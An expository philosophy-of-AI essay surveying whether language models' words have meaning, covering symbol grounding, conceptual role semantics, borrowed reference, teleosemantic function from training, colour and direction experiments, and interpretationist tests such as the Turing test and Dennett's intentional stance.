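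So a person can understand a word reasonably well without the experience that seems to go with it. But Kelli could touch and hear, and adults talked to her about things she was holding, so her case shows only that a learner can do without sight. Harnad's view would lead us to expect her success, since she could connect enough words to the world by touch and hearing to learn others through language.

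### What mathematicians have proved about form

Computer code offers a cleaner test than English, because what a program means is roughly what it does. Programmers often write checks into their programs, such as a line asserting that 2 + 2 equals 4. These *assertions* are themselves text, so a learner that sees only code still gets some evidence of what the code does.

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied how far assertions could take an ideal learner. Their learner can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and it always gets a true answer. Nobody tells it what the values are. It succeeds if it can compute a label μ(e) for each expression e such that two expressions get the same label exactly when they have the same meaning:

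μ(e) = μ(e′) if and only if ⟦e⟧ = ⟦e′⟧

The double brackets stand for what an expression means. The learner can always succeed if the language is *strongly transparent*, meaning that every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible expressions in a fixed order, checks whether each one equals the given expression, and uses the first match as its label. "2 + 2" and "3 + 1" then both receive the label "4".

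The guarantee fails once values depend on context. In most programming languages, "x" can be 3 in one place and 7 in another. Merrill and colleagues construct families of such languages for which no single procedure works on every member. The learner must stop after a finite number of questions, and two languages can match on every answer it has received but differ on a question it never asked.

English isn't strongly transparent. "I" changes its reference with the speaker, and someone can believe that Mark Twain wrote a novel without believing that Samuel Clemens did. But the negative theorem only rules out a method that works for every language in the family, and English might not be one of the hard ones. The positive theorem is also weaker than it first seems, because a learner that groups "2 + 2" with "4" knows that they match but may have no idea that they are about numbers. Harnad would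 say that it is still only connecting symbols to other symbols, as a dictionary does.

Later work replaced the truthful answers with ordinary prediction. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, asked whether a perfect predictor's probabilities could show which sentences entail others. They assumed that speakers are informative and avoid saying what listeners can already infer. After saying "Anna has a poodle", such a speaker has as little reason to add "Anna has a dog" as to repeat herself. They proved that, under these assumptions, comparing how often speakers do these two things is enough to identify entailments, so this part of meaning could be recovered from text alone.

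Merrill, Wu and colleagues tried a similar test on actual language models in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024). The test identified entailments well above chance, though not perfectly, but it worked in the opposite direction from the theory. Sentences entailed by earlier ones tended to be more likely, apparently because real writers often restate and explain what they have just said. The models' probabilities thus carry information about how sentences relate to one another, including entailment, but they don't show what any sentence is about.

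### Do a model's sentences mean anything?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that what a speaker's words mean depends partly on her intentions, and that language models have no suitable intentions. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still say that she said something false, because she meant the animal.

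They extend the point to all words. Nothing about the sound "boot" makes it stand for footwear, and in Britain it can also stand for the storage space in a car. Conventions settle what a word can mean, but what it means on a given occasion depends on which convention the speaker is following. She needn't think about which one that is. On their account, when she says "bat" and means the animal, her intention is implicit and consists in the fact that a thought about the animal explains why she says the word.

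This makes Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise partly a claim about what happens inside a model. They argue that the network receives "bat" as the same vector whether the text is about caves or cricket, so the vector can't settle which is meant. This is true only of the vector entering the first layer. Attention makes the later vectors, which produce the next word, differ with the context. They also say that nothing available to the network shows whether its vectors encode language, proteins or the brain activity of a fish. The same seems true of a neuron, which receives electrical and chemical signals with no label identifying their source. If implicit intentions are internal states that explain speech, finding out whether models have them will take research on trained models.

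Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model's outputs seem meaningful because we treat them as though a competent speaker had produced them. They call this apparent meaning *ersatz meaning*, and compare it to the meaning we might find in an ant's trail that happened to spell out a sentence. They allow that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has real meaning, because the photocopier preserves what Carson meant. A page of the book that a model recites from memory would seem to have real meaning for the same reason, so perhaps only the meaning of the model's new sentences is in doubt.

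To show that models don't preserve meaning in general, proponents of the argument imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the community's texts had the same statistical properties as English texts, a model trained on them would learn the same weights and produce the same outputs. So the weights alone can't settle what the words refer to. But people write "the kettle is boiling" largely because kettles boil. For the other community to produce the same texts, their world would have to match their different meanings in great detail, so it is hard to change the meanings at will while keeping the text fixed. The outputs could also still be meaningful, because they could inherit different meanings from the two communities.

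### Borrowed grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, agree that models produce true and useful sentences about the world, but argue that they do so by *circumventing* the grounding problem instead of solving it. People have already connected words with things by seeing and handling those things and by holding one another accountable for what they say. A model draws on the texts that result, and a reader then interprets its output.

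Their analysis uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes structures through the arrows between them. A person in some situation *h* can consult human texts and draw a set of conclusions, P_human(h). She can also put her question to a model and read its answer, which gives her another set, P_AI(h). The model is *sound* in that situation if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Any conclusion that someone gets from the model but couldn't have drawn from reliable texts is a hallucination. The test is whether those texts support the conclusion, not whether it is true. A shop's customer service chatbot that gives correct programming advice still fails, because the shop's documents don't cover programming.

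Another arrow in the diagram runs from people directly to the world and represents experience. The model has no such arrow. Floridi and colleagues say that a model therefore learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France", not that Paris is the capital of France. They also consider hallucination unavoidable, because a system with no access to Paris can't check whether a likely sentence is true.

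The authors left the arrow out when they drew the diagram, so the mathematics doesn't prove that it is missing. They consider the complaint that a flow chart would have done as well, and defend the notation as a way of making the debate clearer. Their case therefore rests on their other arguments, and one of these creates a problem for it. They accept that a writer who has never been to Paris can write meaningfully about it if she has read reliable documents. Like the model, she learned about Paris from what people say, so the difference between them has to be her experience of other things or her place in a community that holds her responsible for her claims. The next question is whether a system that isn't limited to text could have either of these.

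### Cameras and tools

Bender and Koller's argument was about form alone, so it does not cover systems that also train on images. They accepted that a system might learn some meaning from data that also represented what people were talking about. Harnad's proposal called for something of this kind. If a system can learn to pick out horses and stripes from pictures, it no longer has to start from a dictionary.

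Floridi and colleagues don't think pictures help. In their view, a photograph of a coffee cup is another representation people have made, and a robot's sensor readings are more data to find patterns in. This is close to Searle's answer to the robot reply. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) sums up that answer as the claim that cameras supply "just more Chinese". But a photograph, unlike a description, can show a chip in the cup's rim that nobody has ever noticed. Human vision also starts from signals, which the retina sends to the brain. Floridi and colleagues reply that people have experience and not just representations. If that is the difference, the objection is no longer about training on text, and it would apply to any machine without experience, however it had learned.

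A narrower worry is that a system with a camera might still choose its words mostly from patterns in text. Tests of this have given mixed results so far. Floridi and colleagues cite Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024), who found that models trained on images and text respond to some features of pictures but differ from people over what objects can be used for. They also cite controlled experiments by Shuyu Wu and colleagues (2025), in which a matching scene made the right word more predictable than the words that usually accompany it in text could explain. Switching off some of the components that carried this information made the models' predictions worse. This is evidence that the models connected words to scenes, at least in those tests. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would still not be satisfied, because it doesn't show that the models intended to say anything.

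Tools provide another connection. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a system that deletes a file and then finds that it can't open the file. If A sent such a system a computer program instead of a catapult, it could run the program, see it crash and report what went wrong, which the octopus could not do. The system has access to what words such as "file" and "delete" stand for, and it can find out that it was mistaken about them.

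But van Duijn and colleagues note that this feedback mostly arrives as text and doesn't change the weights without further training. They know of no study that has tested whether acting in this way changes how a model represents the words it uses.

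## How words could carry meaning for a system trained on text

A text-only model has less contact with the world than one with a camera or access to files, but it might not need that contact for its words to have meaning. The argument that it does depends on the assumption that each learner has to connect words to things for herself, which is false under several theories of meaning. According to one, a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words and thoughts, which a model could pick up from text. According to another, a speaker can borrow a word's reference from the people who used it before her. According to a third theory, which concerns internal states rather than words, a state can come to represent something because of the function that training gave it.

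### Meaning from relations

*Conceptual role semantics* is the theory that an expression gets its meaning from the role it plays in inference and thought. For example, "and" means what it does partly because anyone who accepts "it is cold and wet" is ready to accept "it is wet". The philosopher Ned Block, who set out an influential version in 1986, has illustrated the theory with the equation *f = ma*, which relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them. Students learn the terms together by learning to calculate each from the other two, and most people who can do this have little idea what force and mass ultimately are.

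Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use the theory to answer the octopus argument. They point out that "justice" and "wit" are meaningful although there is nothing to point to, and that people can think about an "aphid-sized accordion" although none exists. Even words for ordinary objects depend less on the objects than one might expect. A country could issue postage stamps made of clear glass, or stamps larger than a house for very large parcels, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Most people who know the term "postage stamp" have never considered these possibilities, so their knowledge can't be a list of the things the term refers to. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that people instead know a stamp's role, which is roughly that someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered.

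A model could learn such roles from text because people's concepts influence what they write. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, which gravity produces. Millière and Buckner, in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, trace the idea that a word's contexts reveal its meaning to the linguist Zellig Harris, who proposed it in the 1950s. When a network learns to predict words from their contexts, words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. Some relations between words even become simple arithmetic on the vectors:

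king − man + woman ≈ queen

This is only a small part of a conceptual role. It omits the fact that a king who abdicates is no longer king. Piantadosi and Hill think that large models have learned much more than this, because they can extend stories and solve quantitative problems, which requires using many concepts together correctly. They don't claim that models have human concepts in full. They count reference as one optional part of a word's role, so the octopus has some of the meaning of "coconut" but lacks other parts, such as what a coconut looks like.

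Millière and Buckner question whether the patterns a model learns amount to inferences. Someone who accepts "it is cold and wet" but denies "it is wet" has contradicted herself, whereas a model that gives "it is wet" a low probability after that sentence may only have made a poor prediction. Whether anything in the model works like an inference depends on how the trained network processes sentences. Piantadosi and Hill would agree, since they hold that we cannot learn what a model means by its words from either its architecture or its training data.

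Block's version of the theory also included links from perception to thought and from thought to action. A text-only model has nothing that clearly corresponds to these links. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even if meaning is based on inference, it requires some interaction with the world, such as pointing at a cat and saying "this is a cat".

### Three animals and too many readings

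Bertrand Russell suggested that we know only the structure of the physical world. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman replied that any large enough collection of things can have any structure, so this knowledge would amount to little more than knowing how many things there are. The philosopher Hilary Putnam later made a similar argument about language, showing how to reinterpret a language's words so that every true sentence stays true.

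Suppose a system learns only three sentences: "Dobbin is bigger than Rex", "Rex is bigger than Pip" and "Dobbin is bigger than Pip". The people who wrote them were talking about a horse, a dog and a mouse, but the sentences are also true under other interpretations of the words.

| Expression | Intended reading | Swapped reading | Arbitrary reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dobbin" | the horse | the mouse | the Moon |
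| "Rex" | the dog | the dog | a teaspoon |
| "Pip" | the mouse | the horse | Paris |
| "is bigger than" | is bigger than | is smaller than | comes earlier in the list "the Moon, a teaspoon, Paris" |

Any three things would do. The general method uses a one-to-one rule π that replaces each thing *a* with a thing π(*a*). A name that referred to *a* now refers to π(*a*), and a word for a relation R now stands for

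R* = {(π(a), π(b)) : (a, b) ∈ R}

R holds between *a* and *b* exactly when R* holds between π(*a*) and π(*b*), so every sentence keeps its truth value.

Adding more text doesn't rule out the swapped reading. If we add "Pip squeaks", "squeaks" can be reinterpreted to mean *neighs*. Adding the sentence "'Pip' refers to a mouse" doesn't help either, because "refers" and "mouse" can also be reinterpreted.

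Piantadosi and Hill say that having the right relationships between concepts lets a speaker determine what her words refer to. Newman's argument threatens this claim. The argument matters less for "justice", which may not need to refer to an object. But if nothing about a speaker made her word "horse" refer to horses rather than mice, it would be odd to say she meant *horse* by it. People seem to avoid the problem through what they perceive and do. For example, someone who says she is going to ride Dobbin puts the saddle on the horse.

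Defenders of conceptual roles can reply that some readings are better than others. "Comes earlier in the list" is a strange thing for a word to mean, and the philosopher David Lewis argued that words refer to natural properties and relations where possible. This would rule out the Moon and the teaspoon, but not the swapped reading, because being smaller is as natural a relation as being bigger. The swap works because the three animals form a simple line, which has the same structure in both directions. A larger and less regular set of relations would allow fewer such swaps. If Lewis is right, the relations between words could nearly fix what the words refer to, provided that they match the relations between the things, and researchers can test whether they do.

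### Colours and compass points

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) examined whether text-trained models represent colour words as more similar when the colours look more alike to people. They took 330 colour chips that 51 people had named and placed them in a space where distance corresponds to how different two colours look. They then obtained vectors for the colour words from three models, including BERT, by giving the models simple sentences such as "the skirt is red". For the 18 most common colour words, they compared the similarities between the vectors with the similarities between the colours.

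With these sentences, BERT's best rank correlation was 0.24, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. At that level, BERT's vectors and human vision would agree roughly 62% of the time on which of two pairs of colours was more alike, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation disappeared when Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours. The models had therefore learned a little about how colours are arranged.

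Abdou and colleagues also fitted a linear map from the vectors to the colour space and tested it on chips they had held back. At best, BERT's vectors explained 76 percentage points more of the variation in colour than the same method did with scrambled colours. Vectors made from simple counts of neighbouring words came close, scoring between 70 and 72. The researchers made each chip's vector by averaging the vectors of the names people gave it. Chips that people name in similar ways tend to look alike, so even arbitrary vectors for the names might have done fairly well. The comparison of similarities is better evidence because it doesn't involve a fitted map.

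Text can also mislead a model about colour. *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings* (2025) gives the example of "green banana", which is more common in text than "yellow banana", presumably because people seldom mention the usual colour. Earlier models struggled with such cases. Recent ones have done better with colour, and researchers report promising results for taste, touch, smell and sound.

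A harder test is to teach a model what a few words stand for and see whether it can work out the others. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, compare this to being lost in the woods. Once somebody shows you which way is north, you know which way is south. If they point east by mistake and call it north, you will think west is south, because you are relying on how "north" and "south" relate to each other.

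Patel and Pavlick drew small grids of zeros with a single 1, whose position stood for a direction. A 1 at the top right, for example, meant "northeast". They showed text-only models labelled grids for north, east and northeast, then asked them to label grids for other directions, such as south and west. They did the same with words such as "left" and "right", and with colours written as red, green and blue values. The colour examples included six basic colours and 57 shades close to one of them, such as red, and the questions were about shades further away.

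The models might have seen colour codes or labelled grids on the internet. To control for this, Patel and Pavlick also used rotated worlds, in which every word had the wrong position but the relations between positions stayed the same, and scrambled worlds, which destroyed the relations. These are the percentages of correct first answers from GPT-3, the largest model they tested, for words whose positions it had not seen in the examples:

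| Words | True world | Rotated worlds | Scrambled world | Guessing among relevant words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right and similar | 28 | 27 | 13 | 16 |
| Compass directions | 30 | 29 | 8 | 13 |
| Colours | 23 | 21 | 11 | about 0 |

Four smaller models did little or no better than guessing on the spatial and compass words. GPT-3 was usually wrong too, even with generous scoring that accepted "red" for "deep tuscan red". But its mistakes with colours were often near misses, such as "wine" for dark red. Its answers, including the right ones, were on average 96 units from the correct colour, compared with 175 for random colour names.

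GPT-3 did almost as well in the rotated worlds as in the true one, so it wasn't just using memorized positions for each word. This result also illustrates Newman's point, because the relations between compass words fit a rotated world as well as the real one, and GPT-3 needed examples to determine which world it was in. Once examples showed where a few words belonged, the relations helped it place some of the others. But the examples linked "north" only to the position of a digit in a piece of text, not to a physical direction.

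Larger vocabularies may need less help. Piantadosi and Hill mention work in which researchers matched the words of two languages without telling the program which words corresponded. The relations among thousands of words seem irregular enough to determine a good match by themselves. However, this matches words with other words, and Putnam's reinterpretation could still apply to both languages.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports a match between models that extends to pictures. The researchers took vectors that push a model towards a particular word, fitted a rotation between different models' vectors using 6,000 words, and tested it on 300 others. In one demonstration, they took the difference between "elephant" and "dog" in a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to a second model's internal activity for the left-hand one of two dog photographs.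 Only the second model's answer about that photograph changed. So what the first model had learned about "elephant" from text was close enough to what the second had learned from text and images to affect what the second reported seeing. But the rotation relied on the researchers having already paired up the words used to fit it.

Other evidence suggests that models grasp relations unevenly. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning in eight languages, GPT-4o passed one task 27% of the time in Korean and never in Spanish. A person who knew how the things in a puzzle were arranged could answer about equally well in any language she spoke fluently.

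### When one belief changes

Conceptual role semantics has another problem, which would remain even if relations could fix reference. If a word's meaning is its whole role, any new belief that changes the role also changes the meaning. Two people who disagree about whether a tomato is a fruit would mean slightly different things by "tomato", and it would be unclear what they disagreed about. A change in one word's role would also affect other words. Piantadosi and Hill note that when credit cards became a form of payment, the role of "postage stamp" changed too, because people could now buy stamps with them. Philosophers call this interdependence *meaning holism*. If it holds for a language model, a little further training on medicine might change what the model means by unrelated words such as "Tuesday".

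One response is that only some relations belong to a word's meaning. The meaning of "stamp" might include the fact that stamps pay for delivery, but not the fact that some people collect them. It is hard to find a principled way to separate these relations from the rest, and the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that there isn't one.

Piantadosi and Hill accept that meanings change, but say they usually grow richer. "Water" had a meaning before anyone knew that water is H₂O, and the discovery added new relations to it. Two people's meanings could then be similar enough for them to disagree about tomatoes, even if they were never identical. A critic can object that to judge two roles similar, we have to match the other words in them, whose meanings may also differ. But people change their beliefs all the time, so if human words get their meaning from conceptual roles, holism is as much a difficulty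 for us as for language models.

### Borrowed reference

Putnam also described a case in which roles seem to leave out something important. He said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and his idea of each was the same, roughly a common deciduous tree. Yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, because other people could tell the trees apart and he was using their word. He called this the division of linguistic labour.

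Saul Kripke made a similar case for names. Someone names a baby "Giuseppe Peano", and the name passes from speaker to speaker. A person at the far end of this chain can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, or even while being wrong about him. All that many people believe about Peano is that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, but Richard Dedekind discovered them first. If "Peano" referred to whoever fitted that belief, these people would be talking about Dedekind, and their belief would be true. Kripke thought they were clearly talking about Peano and were mistaken.

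Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this to language models. A model's training text contains the word "Peano", written by people at the end of such chains. If the model counts as a member of their linguistic community, its own use of "Peano" can refer to Peano, as theirs does. The model doesn't need to have met him or to have correct beliefs about him. An ant's trail that happened to spell "Peano" would refer to nobody, because it would have no such history. Millière and Buckner discuss Mandelkern and Linzen's argument, as do van Duijn and colleagues.

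This account avoids Newman's objection because each word's history links it to particular things, even if the relations between a model's words might fit many sets of things. The account assumes that the model produces the same words as the people it learned from. Millière and Buckner note that this isn't obvious, since a model works with tokens that often don't correspond to whole words. This worry seems minor, because a telegraph operator who sends "Peano" one letter at a time still sends the name.

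Kripke held that a speaker who picks up a name joins the chain only if she intends to use it for the same person as whoever she got it from. Someone who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to her pet aardvark has started a new chain. Gary Ostertag raises this requirement as an objection to Mandelkern and Linzen, since it is unclear whether a language model can intend anything.

Steffen Koch replies that a model's design can replace the intention Kripke required. Developers build models to reproduce the patterns in people's writing, which keeps a model's use of a name consistent with people's use of it, as Kripke's condition was meant to do. Koch claims this only for names and for words such as "gold" and "elm". But Kripke's condition also distinguishes Napoleon the emperor from an aardvark with the same name. If a user mentions that her aardvark is called Napoleon, something has to determine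 which of the two the model's next "Napoleon" refers to. Current chatbots usually keep them apart, so Koch could appeal to how the trained model responds to context as well as to its design.

Jessica Pepp drops the requirement altogether. She argues that people sometimes refer to things involuntarily, and that children use names competently without sophisticated intentions about other speakers. Mechanical repetition may therefore be enough to pass on a name's reference. If so, a parrot that has learned to say "Napoleon" might refer to Napoleon. On this view, a model's words can refer much more easily, but doing so is a much smaller achievement. Emma Borg similarly holds that a model's words can have their standard meaning because the model defers to the community that uses them, although it has no original intentionality.

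### Names that nobody has used before

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald call their version of borrowed meaning *bibliotechnism*. They treat a language model as a cultural technology, like a library, whose output is meaningful because people wrote the text it was trained on. They also raise a problem for this view. A chatbot can draw a castle out of keyboard characters, name one of its towers "Oswin", and use that name correctly for the rest of the conversation. Nobody has used "Oswin" for this tower before, so the chatbot can't have borrowed the reference.

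A defender might say that the chatbot borrowed the words "the tower on the left" and used them to set what "Oswin" refers to. Kripke allowed names to begin this way. Astronomers, for example, used "Neptune" to name whatever planet was causing irregularities in another planet's orbit. But deciding that a name will stand for whatever fits a description looks like an intentional act. It is more than repeating a word, so Koch's and Pepp's accounts of borrowing don't explain it.

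Lederman and Mahowald respond by allowing that a model has intentions if treating it as having them best explains its behaviour. Pepp suggests that naming something new requires only *basic reference*, the ability to have a particular object in mind before having a word for it. Pepp also suggests that a model might have this ability through how it processes its input and its own output. Both proposals depend on what the model itself does or contains, whereas the original idea explained a word's meaning almost entirely by the word's history.

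Alternatively, the user might supply the reference. She sees the tower, reads "Oswin" next to it, and takes the name to refer to the tower. That would explain why the name is useful to her without assuming that the model can refer to anything. This explanation is harder to apply to two programs that exchange drawings and names with no person reading them.

### A job that a state can fail at

To say what a model has in mind, we need to know how an internal state could be about anything. According to Millière and Buckner, most theories that try to explain this scientifically require that the state carry information about something and that the system use that information. Some of a frog's nerve cells seem to meet both conditions for representing flies, because they respond when a fly passes and their activity makes the frog snap.

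But the frog will also snap at a bee. If its nerve cells represent whatever sets them off, then they represent flies or bees, and the frog can never be mistaken, because anything that set off the cells would be part of what they represent. This is a problem because a theory of representation has to explain how a state can be wrong.

A common solution is to say that the state has a function, which it can fail to perform. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, because natural selection preserved hearts for pumping blood. Similarly, frogs have these nerve cells because such cells helped earlier frogs catch flies. When a bee sets them off, the cells aren't doing what selection preserved them for, so the frog has misrepresented the bee as a fly.

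Training is also a kind of selection, because it keeps changes to a network's weights that improve the network's score. If a state helps a model choose "are" after "the keys to the cabinet", training may have given it the function of tracking whether the subject is plural, which is a fact about the sentence. But Patrick Butlin doubts that predicting the next token could give a state the function of tracking anything outside language. If most of the training text said that Sydney was the capital of Australia, a state that led the model to write "Sydney" would be doing what training selected it to do, and the mistake about Australia would not lower the model's score.

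In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière argue that training on human preferences can give a model's internal states *referential grounding*, a connection to what they represent. They distinguish this from four other things that people call grounding. Suppose a model gives two answers to a question about Australia, and a rater prefers "Canberra" to "Sydney" because Canberra is the capital. Training then strengthens the internal activity that led to "Canberra" because of a fact about Australia, which reached the model through the rater. Millière and Buckner explain that raters apply standards such as factual accuracy, so training selects states for how well they help the model meet those standards. A state selected in this way has the function of tracking which city is the capital, and it can fail to do so.

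If Mollo and Millière are right, a model doesn't need a camera or a body for its states to be about the world. A camera isn't enough either, because training a network only to match pictures with captions may not select for getting anything right about what the pictures show.

Schüle (2024) disagrees in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, holding that this later training mainly controls a model's output and leaves its core semantic abilities largely unchanged. He points out that earlier GPT models had similar abilities without it, which is evidence that the relevant states were already there. But a state's function depends on why it persists as well as where it came from. Feathers probably kept animals warm before they helped any of them fly, yet they still acquired the function of aiding flight. Later training could likewise give a new function to a state that pretraining produced,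 as long as the training kept that state because it contributed to accurate answers.

It is harder to say what the raters select for. Philosophers have long asked whether natural selection gave the frog's cells the function of detecting flies, or food, or just small dark moving things, since in the frog's pond these usually went together. For a language model, the corresponding question is whether training selects states for tracking the truth or for tracking what raters believe. A rater who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia will reward "Sydney". If a state's function is to produce answers that people approve of, it is about people's opinions, and it fulfils that function even when the answer they approve of is false. Mollo and Millière's argument therefore works best where raters check the facts, or where answers are tested directly rather than judged by people. For example,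 some developers reward a model for writing a program only if the program passes its tests when a computer runs it.

Theories based on history also have a strange consequence. Donald Davidson imagined lightning turning a dead tree in a swamp into an exact physical copy of him, which he called Swampman. Swampman talks and acts just like Davidson, but on these theories his states represent nothing at first, because nothing selected them. Likewise, a model whose weights were random numbers that happened to match a trained model's would give the same answers, but its internal states would represent nothing. People who find this absurd may prefer a theory based on what a system does now. Cameron Buckner has proposed one on which a state represents whatever it tends to indicate better as the system corrects its own errors. This suits an animal that keeps learning, but it is harder to apply to a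 model whose weights stay fixed while people use it.

### Meaningful words without understanding

If borrowed reference works, then when a chatbot writes "the elm is diseased", its sentence is about elms, and it is true or false depending on the tree. It doesn't follow that the chatbot understands the sentence. A tourist can ask where the station is by reading aloud from a Finnish phrasebook without understanding a word of it. Kripke's and Putnam's examples were meant to show how little a speaker needs to know to refer to something, so they are poor evidence that a speaker who refers to something knows much about it.

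If training gives a model's internal states the function of tracking things, then those states are about the world whether or not anyone reads the model's output. This would be a form of original intentionality, which Searle denied to computers. But a frog's nerve cells also represent flies, and few people would say that the frog understands what a fly is. Mollo and Millière say explicitly that they are not claiming language models understand anything, and they think grounded states are unlikely to be enough for understanding.

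Conceptual roles come closer to understanding. Someone understands a good deal about elms if she knows that they are trees, that a beetle can spread a disease among them, and that a diseased elm may have to be cut down. Her understanding consists largely of such connections. A model that had learned these connections and used them in its answers would be more like her than the tourist is like a Finnish speaker. But the connections might not be about elms unless something else tied them to the trees.

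The theories can complement each other. A model's words could get their reference from the people who wrote its training text, while the relations it learned could give it a grasp of which statements follow from which. Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, combines functional, social and causal grounding in this way and concludes that language models already understand language in an elementary sense. Someone who thinks understanding also requires conscious experience could accept Lyre's whole account of grounding and still reject his conclusion.

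## Understanding as what best explains behaviour

One way to judge whether a model's words mean anything to it is to look only at what the system does, and not at where the words came from or the internal states that produced them. On this approach, a system has beliefs and grasps meanings if we can explain and predict its behaviour better by treating it as though it does than by using any rival account. Philosophers call this *interpretationism*. Dennett was its best-known defender, Davidson held a version of it, and Turing relied on a similar idea when he proposed his test for machine intelligence in 1950.

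### The Turing test

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, and proposed a game to replace it. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the judge that it is the human. Turing argued that if judges can't tell which is which, we have no grounds for calling the person intelligent but not the machine. The judge can ask about anything people can put into words, so preparing the machine for one topic isn't enough.

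Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge. The judge had five minutes to exchange messages with a person and an AI system on a split screen, then chose which was human. The systems included the language models GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1. For comparison, Jones and Bergen added the older model GPT-4o and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules.

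GPT-4.5 and Llama each played with two different prompts. The basic prompt told the model to convince the judge that it was human, and gave it some background information such as recent news. The persona prompt also gave it a character to play, a slightly nerdy and introverted 19-year-old. He used slang, mostly wrote fewer than five words at a time, never ended a sentence with a full stop, and didn't know much about the world. These are the percentages of games in which the judge picked the system as the human:

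| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| Llama with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| Llama, basic prompt | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17 | 25 | 21 |

Judges guessing at random would pick the machine as the human half the time. The actual judges weren't just guessing, because they usually spotted ELIZA. In both groups, they picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human significantly more often than the actual human. Turing had predicted that by about the year 2000 an average judge would choose correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. GPT-4.5 met that standard even with the basic prompt, since judges were right only 64% of the time.

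But the persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing its weights. The model presumably understood the judges' questions about as well with either prompt, so the score can't be a good measure of how much it understood. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of how humanlike a system seems. Judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and not knowing something was one of the better signs that a witness was human. Judges most often explained their choices by the style of the writing, and some picked ELIZA as the human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude.

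Jones and Bergen argue that stylistic tricks can't explain the whole result, because the machine had to seem more human than an actual person each time. This doesn't seem right to me as a general rule, because a machine can win on style if most judges go by it.

We would learn more from a longer game with expert judges, which they suggest for future work, because the judges could follow up each answer and check whether the next one was consistent with it.

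### The intentional stance

A machine can meet Dennett's standard without passing for a person. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly.

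Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her son is allergic to peanuts, asks about several other things, and then asks for a satay recipe for the family. From the intentional stance, we can reason as follows:

1. The chatbot believes that her son can't eat peanuts, because she told it so.
2. It knows that satay sauce usually contains peanuts.
3. It wants to give her a recipe that her family can eat.
4. So it will replace the peanuts, or at least warn her about them.

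To predict the reply from the physical stance, we would have to follow billions of calculations for every token. From the design stance, we know that developers trained the model to predict text and to give answers that people rate highly. That leads us to expect a fluent recipe, but gives us no obvious reason to expect sunflower seeds in it.

The same beliefs and wants support further predictions. If the user adds that her son is away this week, the chatbot should be willing to use peanuts again. If she mentioned the allergy in French, the recipe should still leave out peanuts. The more of these predictions come true, the better the case for attributing the beliefs. But predictions can also fail, as when models recommended walking to the car wash. They didn't behave like a helpful adviser who had grasped the problem, so an interpretationist has to withdraw one of the attributions, at least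 for that conversation.

DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that interpretationism attributes mental states to AI systems too freely. We could say, for example, that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees and believes it is colder. But the rule "it turns the heating on below 20 degrees" predicts the thermostat just as well, so an interpretationist doesn't need to attribute beliefs to it. Nobody has an equally simple rule for predicting a chatbot.

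Davidson thought we have to interpret a speaker's words and beliefs together. If someone says "There's a fox" whenever a badger passes, she may think that badgers are foxes, or she may use "fox" to mean badger. We can decide only by making the best overall sense of what she says and does. On this view, there is no fact about what she means that an ideal interpreter would miss. But Davidson agreed with Dennett only in part, because he set further conditions on thought that a language model might not meet.

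### Is there anything more to understanding?

Many people will feel that this leaves out whether the chatbot really understands. Dennett answered that patterns in behaviour are real, and that to have beliefs is to show the right kind of pattern. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, compare such patterns to the "gliders" in the Game of Life, a simulation in which squares on a grid turn on and off according to a few rules about their neighbours. A glider is a small pattern of squares that travels diagonally across the grid. Someone who knows about gliders can predict a glider's position in 100 steps without calculating what happens to every square. It would be odd to ask whether it is really a glider or the squares are only behaving as though there were one.

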